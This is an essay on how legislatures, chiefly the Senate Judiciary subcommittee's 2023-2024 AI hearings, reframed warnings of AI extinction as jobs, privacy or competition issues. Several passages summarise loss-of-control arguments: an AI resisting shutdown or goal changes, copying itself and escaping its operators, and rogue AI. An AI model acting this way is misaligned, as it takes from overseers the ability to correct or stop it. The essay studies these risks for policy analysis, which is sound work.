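# How Legislatures Turn Warnings of AI Extinction into Familiar Policy Problems

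## What the warnings say, what a hearing does, and how framing is studied

Since 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies have told legislators in Washington and London that future AI systems could cause human extinction. Legislators mostly take up such claims in committees, small groups of members that each cover a set of subjects and question witnesses in public. Committees have often responded to the extinction claim with questions about unemployment, privacy, competition with China, hacking or economic growth. Political scientists have studied for decades how officials decide what kind of problem a new issue is, and how that decision determines who deals with it and which remedies anyone considers. Most of the terms for describing what happened to the AI warnings come from their work.

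### The warning

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, headed the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ted Lieu, a sitting member of Congress, also signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that the third laureate, Yann LeCun of Meta, did not sign, and neither did Meta's leaders.

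The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. They explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted experts who shared the concern to know how many others did. The statement gives no mechanism, probability, date or policy, so a legislator who read it would learn how large the danger was but not how it might come about or what to put in a bill. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added some detail. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, asked for guardrails and new institutions and compared the moment to the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb. He also listed misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks that governments had to address at the same time, so the center's own publicity presented the extinction warning alongside ordinary harms from the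 first day.

Loss of control is the dominant mechanism in the literature. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument in five steps, none of which requires anyone to be malicious or break a law. First, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Second, almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged, because these make it more likely to reach the goal. Third, a system that can improve itself could pass human intelligence quickly, since each improvement makes the next one easier. Fourth, people notice that the system is doing the wrong thing and try to shut it down or change its goals, and it resists. Fifth, if the system has by then far outgrown human ability,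 it can anticipate whatever they try, and they do not regain control.

Misuse is a separate route, in which a person uses AI to make a weapon, most worryingly a pathogen. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Misuse has a human culprit, and legislatures have long experience writing laws against culprits, but that experience helps them much less with loss of control.

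### Extinction, catastrophe and ordinary harm

People on both sides of the argument use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing. Swoboda and colleagues note that critics such as the researcher Joy Buolamwini shift between lethal weapons and structural violence, and that Bengio uses "catastrophic risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. The philosopher Toby Ord counts extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia as existential. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the word for extinction.

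An extinction-level warning here means a claim that AI could kill all or nearly all people, or permanently take control from them. A catastrophe is a huge disaster that most people and institutions survive, such as a pandemic that kills ten million people. Ordinary harms are those legislatures deal with every session, such as biased hiring tools, voice-cloning scams that target pensioners, and job losses.

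These categories differ in more than the number of dead. After an ordinary harm, and after nearly any catastrophe, there are still people to sue, claim compensation or hold an inquiry, and legislators can write a better law. Most safety regulation developed this way. Extinction would leave nobody to do any of this, so any oversight of it has to work beforehand.

### Hearings and inquiries

At a congressional hearing, members of a committee question witnesses, nearly always in public. *Types of Committee Hearings* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) distinguishes four kinds, which often overlap. Legislative hearings gather information for a possible bill, oversight hearings review how the executive branch carries out policy, investigative hearings look into alleged wrongdoing, and confirmation hearings examine the president's nominees. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, picks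 the subject and most of the witnesses and has wide freedom in running the session. The minority party can usually invite a witness too. Most witnesses come willingly, but a committee can compel the others. Every standing House committee except Rules can demand testimony and documents by subpoena, a legally binding order, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Table of Authorities of House and Senate Committees* (2023).

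Members then take turns, typically five minutes each. This leaves time for one prepared question and perhaps a follow-up, which favours subjects the member and staff already know.

A hearing may lead to nothing, since Congress does not have to draft a bill or vote on one afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (2006), staff may summarise the testimony, send witnesses further questions and prepare a transcript. Still, holding a hearing shows that a committee thinks the subject is worth its time.

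British select committees work differently. In the House of Commons, most of them shadow one government department, and their members are MPs who are not ministers. The House of Lords has its own committees, organised by subject. A committee chooses a topic for an inquiry, publishes its terms of reference and invites written evidence from anyone. It then questions selected witnesses over weeks or months and agrees a report with recommendations. By convention, the government replies within about two months. Commons committees can send for "persons, papers and records", but they cannot order members of either House to attend and can do little to punish a refusal. The parties share the Commons chairs roughly in proportion to their seats, and MPs elect most chairs by secret ballot, so an opposition MP can lead an inquiry that embarrasses ministers.

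British select committees do not normally write or amend bills; other committees do that. A select committee's inquiry into an extinction warning therefore ends with a written judgement that ministers have to answer. An American committee could go on to write the law itself, but it may produce only a transcript.

### Why turf shapes the questions

A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects it has the right to handle, and members of Congress fight over it. *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (King 1994) traces jurisdiction to the chambers' written rules, which assign most committees ten to fifteen subjects, and to precedent. When the rules do not clearly cover a new bill, the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, must refer it to a committee within 24 hours. The parliamentarian goes by "the weight of the bill", which in practice means choosing the committee with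 the closest expertise, and that choice binds later bills on the same subject.

So members look for unclaimed subjects, and some committees employ staff whose job includes protecting the committee's jurisdiction. Hearings help members claim these subjects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*, a member who introduces a bill soon after hearings on its subject signals that the bill belongs with his or her own committee. A chair who wants a share of AI policy therefore has good reason to hold an AI hearing and to focus it on matters the committee can plausibly claim. No committee's list of subjects includes human extinction, but the judiciary committees can reach AI through liability or copyright, and the commerce committees through consumer protection.

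House rules also divide oversight by subject. Each standing committee must keep reviewing the laws within its own subjects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* (2020), so no committee has anything to review when Congress has passed no law on a danger.

King did not think this made Congress rigid. He coded 2,534 hearings that the House Commerce Committee held between 1947 and 1990 and found 221 distinct topics. He argued that committees continually pick up new subjects through referrals, years before anyone changes the written rules. Committees claimed consumer protection and national energy strategy this way. But they rarely merge their views of a subject, and even when several share a bill, each keeps to its own part.

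A new danger occasionally gets its own committee. In *Statement by Professor David C. King* (2003), King advised a temporary House committee on how to become the permanent committee on homeland security. He proposed taking immigration from Judiciary, customs from Ways and Means, and airport security from Transportation. The House created the permanent committee in 2005, after the attacks of September 2001 had killed nearly 3,000 people. Even after those attacks, King had warned that members almost never vote to change their own committees' powers.

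### The theory

*Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), gives the definition that most later work starts from. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient (easier to notice and remember) to promote a particular reading. A full frame defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news, which picked out foreign civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended supporting the other side.

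He also pointed out that a text need not do all four. The 2023 statement identifies extinction as the problem, and the words "global priority" express a judgement. But it gives only "AI" as the cause and only "mitigating" as the remedy. Whoever takes up the statement has to fill in the details of both, and will tend to do so with whatever ideas they already have.

Entman drew on psychological research into schemata, the stored clusters of ideas that people use to process what they hear. An audience may miss a heavily stressed idea that fits none of its schemata, but a message that does fit can register after a single mention. A frame can also influence people through what it leaves out. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would kill 600. When the researchers described the safe option as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose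 it; when they described the same option as letting 400 die, 22 per cent did. Entman noted that American elites debating Iraq before the 1991 war argued about whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, and that hardly anyone in the news raised negotiation. A debate over whether to build advanced AI quickly or carefully could similarly exclude the option of not building it.

Political scientists call the competition between frames "problem definition." Rochefort and Cobb (1993), in *Problem Definition, Agenda Access, and Policy Choice*, argued that it continues throughout the life of a policy, from the first airing of an issue to the final statute, and complained that scholars had left the idea undeveloped. The competing sides disagree about where a problem comes from and what it signifies, and the answers do much to determine the remedy. If a drug habit is defined as an illness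 rather than a crime, for example, the money goes to clinics instead of the police.

A problem must also get noticed, which is the subject of research on agenda-setting. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described three largely independent streams: problems, worked-out policy proposals, and politics, which includes public mood, elections, and changes of government. Occasionally the three meet and open a "policy window," when a prepared advocate can push a proposal through. Proposals often exist before the problems they end up solving, so a danger without a drafted bill is at a disadvantage. Someone who has already written a bill for a different problem can use the new attention to advance that bill instead.

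Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy stays stable for decades and then changes abruptly. Their answer, restated in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006), begins with governments' limited attention. Governments leave most issues to small communities of specialists, who make small adjustments out of the public eye. Each community depends on a policy image, which is a simple and attractive way of understanding the subject, and a venue, which is the committee, agency or court with authority over it. Such a community controlled American civilian nuclear power while people associated it with progress and technical expertise. When opponents linked nuclear power to danger and environmental damage, other institutions felt entitled to step in and the specialists' monopoly began to collapse.

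Change then reinforces itself. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues add that attention is only a precondition for reform, which often fails at the decision stage. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (2010), Baumgartner and Jones write that the institutions created by a burst of attention last for decades, until a later burst sweeps them away.

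In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs proposed an issue-attention cycle with five stages: experts know about a problem that the public ignores; the public discovers it with alarm and enthusiasm; people realise what a solution would cost; interest declines; and the issue enters a long period of little attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) argues that the outcome depends on whether the costs become clear before or after the government sets up an organisation, which Downs left vague. The issue fades if the costs become clear first, but an agency that already has a budget and staff does not close itself down when the public loses interest.

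They tested the idea on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a peak decade. In five areas, activity after the peak averaged 66 per cent above its earlier level, so attention fell but did not return to where it began. The measure is rough because governments can reorganise agencies without changing any policy. Also, by the study's own count, education, one of the five areas, peaked in the 1970s, too late for a proper comparison. Still, the direction of the result agrees with what Baumgartner and Jones found using other methods.

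Once an agency exists, legislators have to oversee it. In a 1984 article, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways of doing so, which Magazinnik summarises for MIT students in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge agencies in court, and waits for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members who want re-election prefer fire alarms, because other people do the monitoring and members get credit for stepping in to help. They concluded that Congress neglects oversight much less than it appears to. Rachel Potter, a later scholar of the bureaucracy, objected that agencies act first and write procedures that suit them,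 rather than waiting to be overseen.

Fire-alarm oversight works well for ordinary harms because they leave many people with complaints. An extinction-level danger produces no victims until it is too late, and the people most likely to notice it early are employees of the companies building the systems. Unless the law protects those employees when they speak up, legislators have to fund patrol oversight, which, according to McCubbins and Schwartz, is the kind they least like doing.

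### Five things a committee can do with a warning

The five labels below are not standard terms, because this literature has none for what happens to a warning in a committee hearing. Suppose a witness has just testified that a future AI system could escape its operators' control and kill everyone.

| Operation | What the committee does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replaces the danger with a different, familiar one | "You're right to worry. How many truck drivers will be out of work?" |
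| Listing | Makes extinction one item in a list of ordinary harms | "Witnesses raised bias, copyright, scams, deepfakes and human extinction." |
| Capping | Measures the danger on a scale whose top category falls far short of extinction | "We rate this 'severe', our highest level: damage above £1 billion." |
| Rerouting | Keeps the danger but treats it under an existing body of law | "An AI that breaks into other computers is committing an offence under the hacking statutes." |
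| Counter-framing | Answers with a rival danger that calls for the opposite policy | "If we slow down, Beijing gets there first." |

Substitution is the easiest to spot on a transcript, as when a senator in May 2023 took Altman's old warning about humanity's survival to be about jobs. Rerouting is harder to judge because the danger stays in the record and the existing law may help a little. But each law assumes a particular kind of cause. Hacking statutes apply to intruders, and product liability applies to defects that injure customers. A loss of control may involve none of these until it is too late to act.

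In Entman's terms, the operations act on different parts of the frame. Substitution changes the problem, while rerouting mostly changes the cause and the remedy. Counter-framing can keep the witness's facts but reverse the remedy. Listing changes only salience. Capping is more common among people who write risk registers and statutes than among members asking questions, and it can be innocent, because any scale needs an upper limit. A committee can perform several of these operations in one afternoon.

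### Four tests of durable oversight

Oversight is durable if it meets four tests: it takes the form of a legal duty or a standing body, it can obtain information, it reports regularly, and it continues after attention fades and the majority that created it loses power.

First, a statute or standing rule must create the duty; a company's promise or a minister's assurance does not count. Second, the overseers must be able to get information from people who would rather not give it. Third, they must report on a schedule, whether or not the subject is in the news. Fourth, the arrangement must survive at least one change of majority in the legislature that made it, so this criterion can only be applied in hindsight.

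A hearing on its own passes about half of the tests. Chamber rules authorise it, and the committee can subpoena documents. But the committee doesn't have to return to the subject, the House of Representatives adopts its rules again every two years, and a change of majority brings new chairs with their own interests. A select committee inquiry does slightly better because it gets one formal reply from the government. A body could pass all four tests and still report on time about the wrong danger, so the framing that led to its creation needs to be examined separately.

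### Three ways to read the pattern

When a committee turns an extinction warning into a question about jobs, an observer may conclude that its members failed to hear the warning. Entman's account of schemata makes this quite possible even if the members are neither stupid nor cynical. They have spent their careers on issues like employment and crime, they have five minutes to ask questions, and a machine that resists being switched off matches nothing they have dealt with. But Entman also gives reason not to conclude this too quickly. He says researchers who claim that an audience has reframed a message must show that it did, and that they did not cause the reframing themselves.

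Others see this translation as the normal way legislatures make a problem workable. King's evidence indicates that a new subject has to enter through some committee's existing jurisdiction, and that parliamentarians deliberately choose the nearest committee for its expertise. Baumgartner and Jones would add that governments cope with thousands of issues at once by dividing them among specialists. Nobody can mark up a bill against extinction in general, so someone has to turn the warning into reporting duties, licences, inspections or a ban. The difficulty with this view is that the resulting policy may not address the original danger. A retraining grant for truck drivers is workable, but it would do nothing about a system that has escaped its operators.

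Members may also have understood the claim and discounted it, as some experts do. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called the idea of AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in 2024, and said the focus on it draws attention from things that matter now. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, regards the idea as a diversion by people with money in AI companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* warned that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations and lets a few executives dominate the debate over regulation.

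Swoboda and colleagues found the causal links in this distraction argument weak. They saw no evidence that talk of extinction had brought in the investment. ChatGPT was a simpler explanation, and more money could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. Executives did sign the 2023 statement, but so did academics, politicians and philanthropists with nothing to sell. These points answer the complaint about distraction but not Mitchell's other point, that extinction is improbable. Improbability alone does not justify legislators' silence, however, because even a one per cent chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of some 80 million lives.

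Each of the three readings would show up differently in a hearing transcript. Members who did not take in the warning will answer a claim the witness did not make, and will seem not to notice when the witness corrects them. Members who are trying to make the problem workable will ask which agency could do the job and what powers it would need. Members who doubt the warning will ask how likely extinction is and how anyone knows.

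## Senate Judiciary hearings, 2023 to 2024: extinction heard as unemployment

Between May 2023 and September 2024, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired them and wrote a joint plan for legislation with Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican. At the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, Blumenthal read out a warning about the end of humanity and took it to be about jobs. The later hearings make it possible to check whether he had simply misunderstood the warning and whether that mattered.

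### One question and four answers

The witnesses on 16 May were Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising current AI systems. The website Tech Policy Press published a rush transcript of the session (Hendrix, 2023).

Blumenthal opened by playing a recording of his voice, cloned by software from his speeches, reading words written by ChatGPT. Before any witness spoke, he went through harms that people had already seen, such as fraud and housing discrimination, and said that for him "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was the displacement of millions of workers.

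In his first round of questions, Blumenthal asked Altman whether independent laboratories should give AI products something like nutrition labels. He then returned to jobs, reading out Altman's sentence calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind" the effect on jobs, and Blumenthal again called this his own biggest nightmare. He ended by asking what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared the concern about jobs.

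Altman answered the second question, about jobs. He expected a significant effect on employment but said nobody could predict it in detail. He called GPT-4, his company's newest model, "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He was very optimistic about the jobs of the future. Montgomery asked "On the jobs point?" and described IBM's training courses. Marcus said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in fifty years. Then, unsure whether the rules allowed it, he added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

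Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He did not name any of these ways, and Blumenthal did not ask him to. Blumenthal thanked Altman and IBM for setting an example to other companies, then gave the floor to Hawley.

The sentence Blumenthal read comes from Altman's blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, where it appears under the heading "Why you should fear machine intelligence". Altman wrote the post in 2015, before the founding of OpenAI, according to a later repost, *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*. In the next sentence he compares the danger with an engineered virus, which he thought more certain to happen but "unlikely to destroy every human in the universe". The comparison makes clear that he was writing about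 extinction, not unemployment.

### What each speaker could have meant

Blumenthal may have misunderstood the quotation. He probably got it from a staff briefing, perhaps without its context, and matched it to the worst outcome he already had in mind. Entman's schemata are supposed to work this way, and Blumenthal's reaction to Marcus supports this explanation. Marcus told him plainly that he had the wrong fear, Altman gave a vague answer, and Blumenthal moved on.

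But Blumenthal said "may have" and asked an open question. He could have been using a striking quotation to introduce a subject he had already planned to raise, as politicians often do. Or he could have been offering Altman a respectable interpretation of a sentence that would have sounded eccentric in a Senate hearing in May 2023. He had also met Altman in private, so the transcript does not record everything Altman had told him.

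Altman's part is harder to excuse, since he knew what he had meant. He may have taken the question to be about GPT-4, which he did not think could kill everyone, and answered only the part that applied to it. Less charitably, as the head of a company selling a chatbot, he may not have wanted to tell senators on live television that its successors might end the human race. He had not changed his mind about the danger. Six days later *Governance of superintelligence*, which he wrote with Brockman and Sutskever, argued that trying to stop the creation of superintelligence would itself be risky, and eight days after that he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Yet at the hearing, even after a direct question and a prompt from the witness next to him, he replaced "the continued existence of humanity" with "significant harm to the world", a phrase broad enough to include a severe recession.

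Montgomery answered the question as the chairman had framed it. Marcus, oddly, was the most sceptical of the three that superhuman AI was close. He may have wanted the fear on the record because he thought the public should know what AI executives believe, whether or not they are right. Near the end of the hearing he said "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risks", but added that he did not think things had reached that point yet. Altman agreed that the senators had spent most of the day on current risks and called this appropriate, though he hoped they would also spend time on later ones.

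Blumenthal proposed substituting unemployment for extinction, Altman and Montgomery accepted the substitution, and the only person who objected did not say what the right answer was.

### What else thirteen senators asked about

Thirteen senators spoke on 16 May, many of them from outside the subcommittee. Most of their questions fell under six headings.

| Subject | How it came up |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Blumenthal's nightmare, and the first item on a list of harms that Hawley read out near the end |
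| Elections | Amy Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about queues at a polling place in Minnesota, and it sent voters to an invented address |
| Privacy | Marsha Blackburn and Jon Ossoff asked about a national privacy law |
| Copyright | Blackburn had asked for a song that sounded like Garth Brooks, and wanted to know who would pay him |
| Children | Ossoff warned Altman that the subcommittee would look "very harshly" on technology that harms children |
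| Competition | Cory Booker worried that a few companies would control AI; Lindsey Graham and Blumenthal worried about China |

Bias, local news, drones and medical misinformation also came up. Senators discussed social media throughout the day, because nearly all of them regarded Congress's failure to regulate it as the mistake to avoid repeating.

Hawley's list of five harms is a good example of what a committee keeps: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour, manipulation of opinion, and damage to free elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" and then brought up an open letter in which Marcus, Elon Musk and others had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter had also asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, but Hawley raised only the pause. Marcus, who had signed, said he supported the letter's spirit but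 would rather hold back deployment than research. Altman thought a pause with no safety standards behind it was the wrong approach. Blumenthal said that adversaries would not stop and that stopping outright would mean sticking "our head in the sand", and Booker said "Nobody's pausing". Members of both parties took part in this counter-framing.

One senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, did state the extinction premise outright. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could, on purpose or by accident, use AI "to kill all of us" painfully. He then asked what two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day.

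Kennedy got more detail out of the witnesses than anyone else that day. Montgomery suggested disclosure of training data, impact assessments, and a definition of the highest-risk uses, as she had in answer to every other question. Marcus wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines, then an agency that could recall products, then money for safety research. Altman wanted an agency to license the most capable systems, a set of tests that a model must pass, and independent audits. One of his tests would check whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". No one came closer to describing a loss of control on 16 May, and Altman said it because Kennedy had told him to assume the worst. In Kennedy's own scenario, the killers were people, not a machine that resisted its owners. Kennedy then asked whether Altman would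 be qualified to run such an agency, and whether he made a lot of money.

### The remedies on the table

IBM's proposal, which Montgomery called "precision regulation", would regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Congress would define which uses are high-risk, such as hiring or elections, and put the strictest duties on those. The approach suits ordinary harms but does little about a system that becomes dangerous during training, before anyone has used it. Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help commit election fraud.

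Altman proposed licensing AI systems. When Ossoff pressed him for a definition, he said the easy threshold was the amount of computing used in training, but a better one was what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents. He told Hirono that existing models did not need a licensing agency, but that he wanted one as models approached AGI. This proposal could in principle have addressed an extinction-level danger in time. Marcus favoured a cabinet-level agency and an international body, and wanted companies to make a safety case, checked by outside scientists, before release. He also warned that regulation might keep out small firms and change nothing else, a common suspicion when a market leader asks for licences.

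Graham, Durbin and Peter Welch liked the idea of an agency, and Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which need a licence to be built. Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and proposed letting people sue instead. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, although the threat of suits over smaller failures might make companies more careful in general. Blumenthal told the witnesses that "you guys will run circles around" any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

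### July 2023: the chairman understands

Ten weeks later the subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. All three talked about losing control of AI in more detail than Altman had.

Amodei said that bias and misinformation were already here, misuse by people with dangerous scientific aims would come next, and truly autonomous systems that might threaten humanity would come last. He spent most of his time on misuse. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that existing models could supply some of the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply the rest within two to three years.

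Bengio said that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates for human-level AI from decades or centuries to years or decades, and that even five years would be too short to prepare. He wanted licences and audits, and also research on defences against "rogue AIs", since some people would break any rule. He roughly calculated that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of a hundred. Russell recalled Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would take control once they outstripped human powers. He compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to announce their arrival. He proposed a mandatory kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself, and compulsory recall of systems that violate the rules. By his figures, investors were putting about ten billion dollars a month into companies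 pursuing AGI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and no agency could match that. The threat of a recall would make those companies spend some of their own money on understanding their products.

Senator Blumenthal had plainly absorbed the extinction warnings in the written testimony. In his opening remarks, published by his office as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he mentioned "potentially even human extinction", a device that resists being turned off, and an AI that starts a nuclear exchange over an attack that never happened. He called the witnesses' views objective and fact-based. Later he said that superhuman AI made him think of a system that could, "on its own", develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. He asked whether countermeasures were within human reach and whether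 a new agency should develop them. He also asked Amodei about "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for a way to shut a system down, and Amodei agreed that the law should require them.

These are the questions of someone trying to make a danger manageable. Blumenthal was also still worried about jobs. "The dangers are not just extinction, but the loss of jobs", he said, oddly presenting unemployment as the further danger.

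However, no other senator showed a similar change of view. Four senators spoke that day, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), compared with thirteen in May, though some of the difference may be because it was a travel day. Blumenthal's own first question was about threats to the 2024 election because, he said, nothing focuses Congress's attention like an election. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the chip supply, and Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for OpenAI for less than four dollars an hour. Klobuchar asked about fake videos of candidates and scammers who imitate a grandchild's voice. Blackburn asked about privacy and about a country singer who had to refresh a Spotify playlist thirteen times before it offered a song by a woman.

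None of these senators disputed the warning they had just heard from three experts, and none asked how likely extinction was. They went on to the subjects they had come to discuss. The witnesses made this easy, since they were polite and had all listed ordinary harms alongside the extreme ones. Amodei's first recommendation had been to secure the supply chain for AI chips, which gave Hawley an opening to bring up Taiwan.

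### A framework without a bill

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley announced a "bipartisan framework" for an AI law, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists its five parts:

- a licensing regime under an independent oversight body
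- legal accountability for harms
- national security and international competition
- transparency
- protection of consumers and children

Altman and the July witnesses had some influence on the first part. Companies building sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register, and the new body could audit them. The second part was Hawley's. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* notes that people could sue companies directly for breaching their privacy, violating their civil rights or causing other harms. The senators would also have made clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI.

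Neither extinction nor loss of control appears among the framework's headings. A well-staffed oversight body might have dealt with them anyway, because the framework left the meaning of "high-risk" open, so one can fairly argue that the July testimony survived as a power to license. But the framework rerouted the phrase "safety brakes" to a different danger. The phrase had meant a way to stop a system spreading out of control when it was used in July, but it appeared in the framework under consumer protection, where it meant telling people that an AI had made a decision about them and giving them a right to human review.

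Four days after the announcement, Blumenthal opened the third hearing by describing his exchange with Altman in May. He recalled asking Altman for his greatest fear and said, "I said my nightmare is the massive unemployment that could be created." *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, leaves out the sentence about humanity's existence, Marcus's correction and Altman's reply. The July hearing had taken place seven weeks earlier, so he can no longer have thought that AI scientists were mainly afraid of unemployment. He went on to say that unemployment was "an issue we don't deal with directly here", and the framework left it out along with extinction.

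The fourth and fifth hearings, in January and April 2024, dealt with journalism and with election deepfakes.

### The Senate leadership's route

Meanwhile, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine closed "insight forums" between September and December 2023, where executives, academics and campaigners briefed senators. One of the last was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". It was unusual for a legislature to devote a session so directly to the extinction warning.

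The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a "roadmap" called *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter covering the extinction warning was titled "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" and came after chapters on innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and copyright. The main recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-military AI research and development to at least 32 billion dollars a year. The senators also asked committees to work out when the government should require testing of dangerous models before release, and to define AGI, estimate the likelihood and size of its risks, and then develop a policy. These requests were sensible, but the senators had spent months discussing the warning in forums instead of committees, and they now returned it to the committees as a research question with no deadline or draft bill.

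In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework that covered only extreme risks, which they defined as AI that could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or mount major cyberattacks. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model then on the market had used, and developers would need a licence before releasing them. The senators left open whether the overseer should be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a coordinating body or a new agency.

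The proposal from Romney and his colleagues was the most serious attempt of the period to keep the size of the danger in view, but it treated the danger as a matter of weapons and enemies and left out loss of control. Licensing the largest models might have helped with both problems. Joined by Maggie Hassan, the group introduced the proposal as a bill in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. They called it the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a title about competition for a bill meant to restrain the most powerful AI systems.

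### The insiders, September 2024

The sixth hearing, on 17 September 2024, brought the bluntest testimony. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the subcommittee that many people inside the leading companies believe AI as smart as humans could at worst "lead to literal human extinction" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). William Saunders, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI for three years, put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10 per cent or more. He had resigned because he did not think the company was preparing for it. He said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have got past the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models.

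No senator asked Toner about extinction. Klobuchar returned to journalism and election deepfakes, and Kennedy asked whether a robot would have to identify itself as one. Blackburn again asked for a privacy law, though she also asked a good question about how systems that act differ from systems that only answer. Hawley, to his credit, asked Toner about China in order to rebut the argument that competition is a reason not to regulate. She said that the competition was real but that people used it as an "all-purpose excuse to not regulate".

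The most useful exchange concerned whistleblowers. Toner explained that existing protections mostly cover employees who report a breach of the law. Since no law required AI companies to make their systems safe, an employee who saw something frightening might have no breach to report. Saunders wanted protection for people who report a risk to society, whether or not it involves a breach of the law, but Congress had not yet provided it. He had learned on leaving that OpenAI would take back departing employees' equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it.

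At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to guess when AI would match human intelligence. After Saunders gave his 10 per cent estimate, David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, told the chairman that the answer might not matter much. He said he had been in a room with hundreds of researchers who worried about human extinction, while he worried about bias and deepfakes, and they had hardly disagreed about policy. They all wanted licensing, registration, liability and a way to identify AI-generated content. Blumenthal told him he was "absolutely right".

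If Harris's argument is correct, translating extinction into familiar problems does no harm. The argument holds for some measures, since a licensing body that inspects models before release could check both for a tendency to discriminate and for an ability to escape. But labels on AI-made pictures do nothing about a system its makers cannot switch off. And measures that address both kinds of problem help only if they pass. At the same hearing, when the framework was a year old, Harris said he looked forward to seeing its legislative text, and Blumenthal hoped it would be available "very, very shortly".

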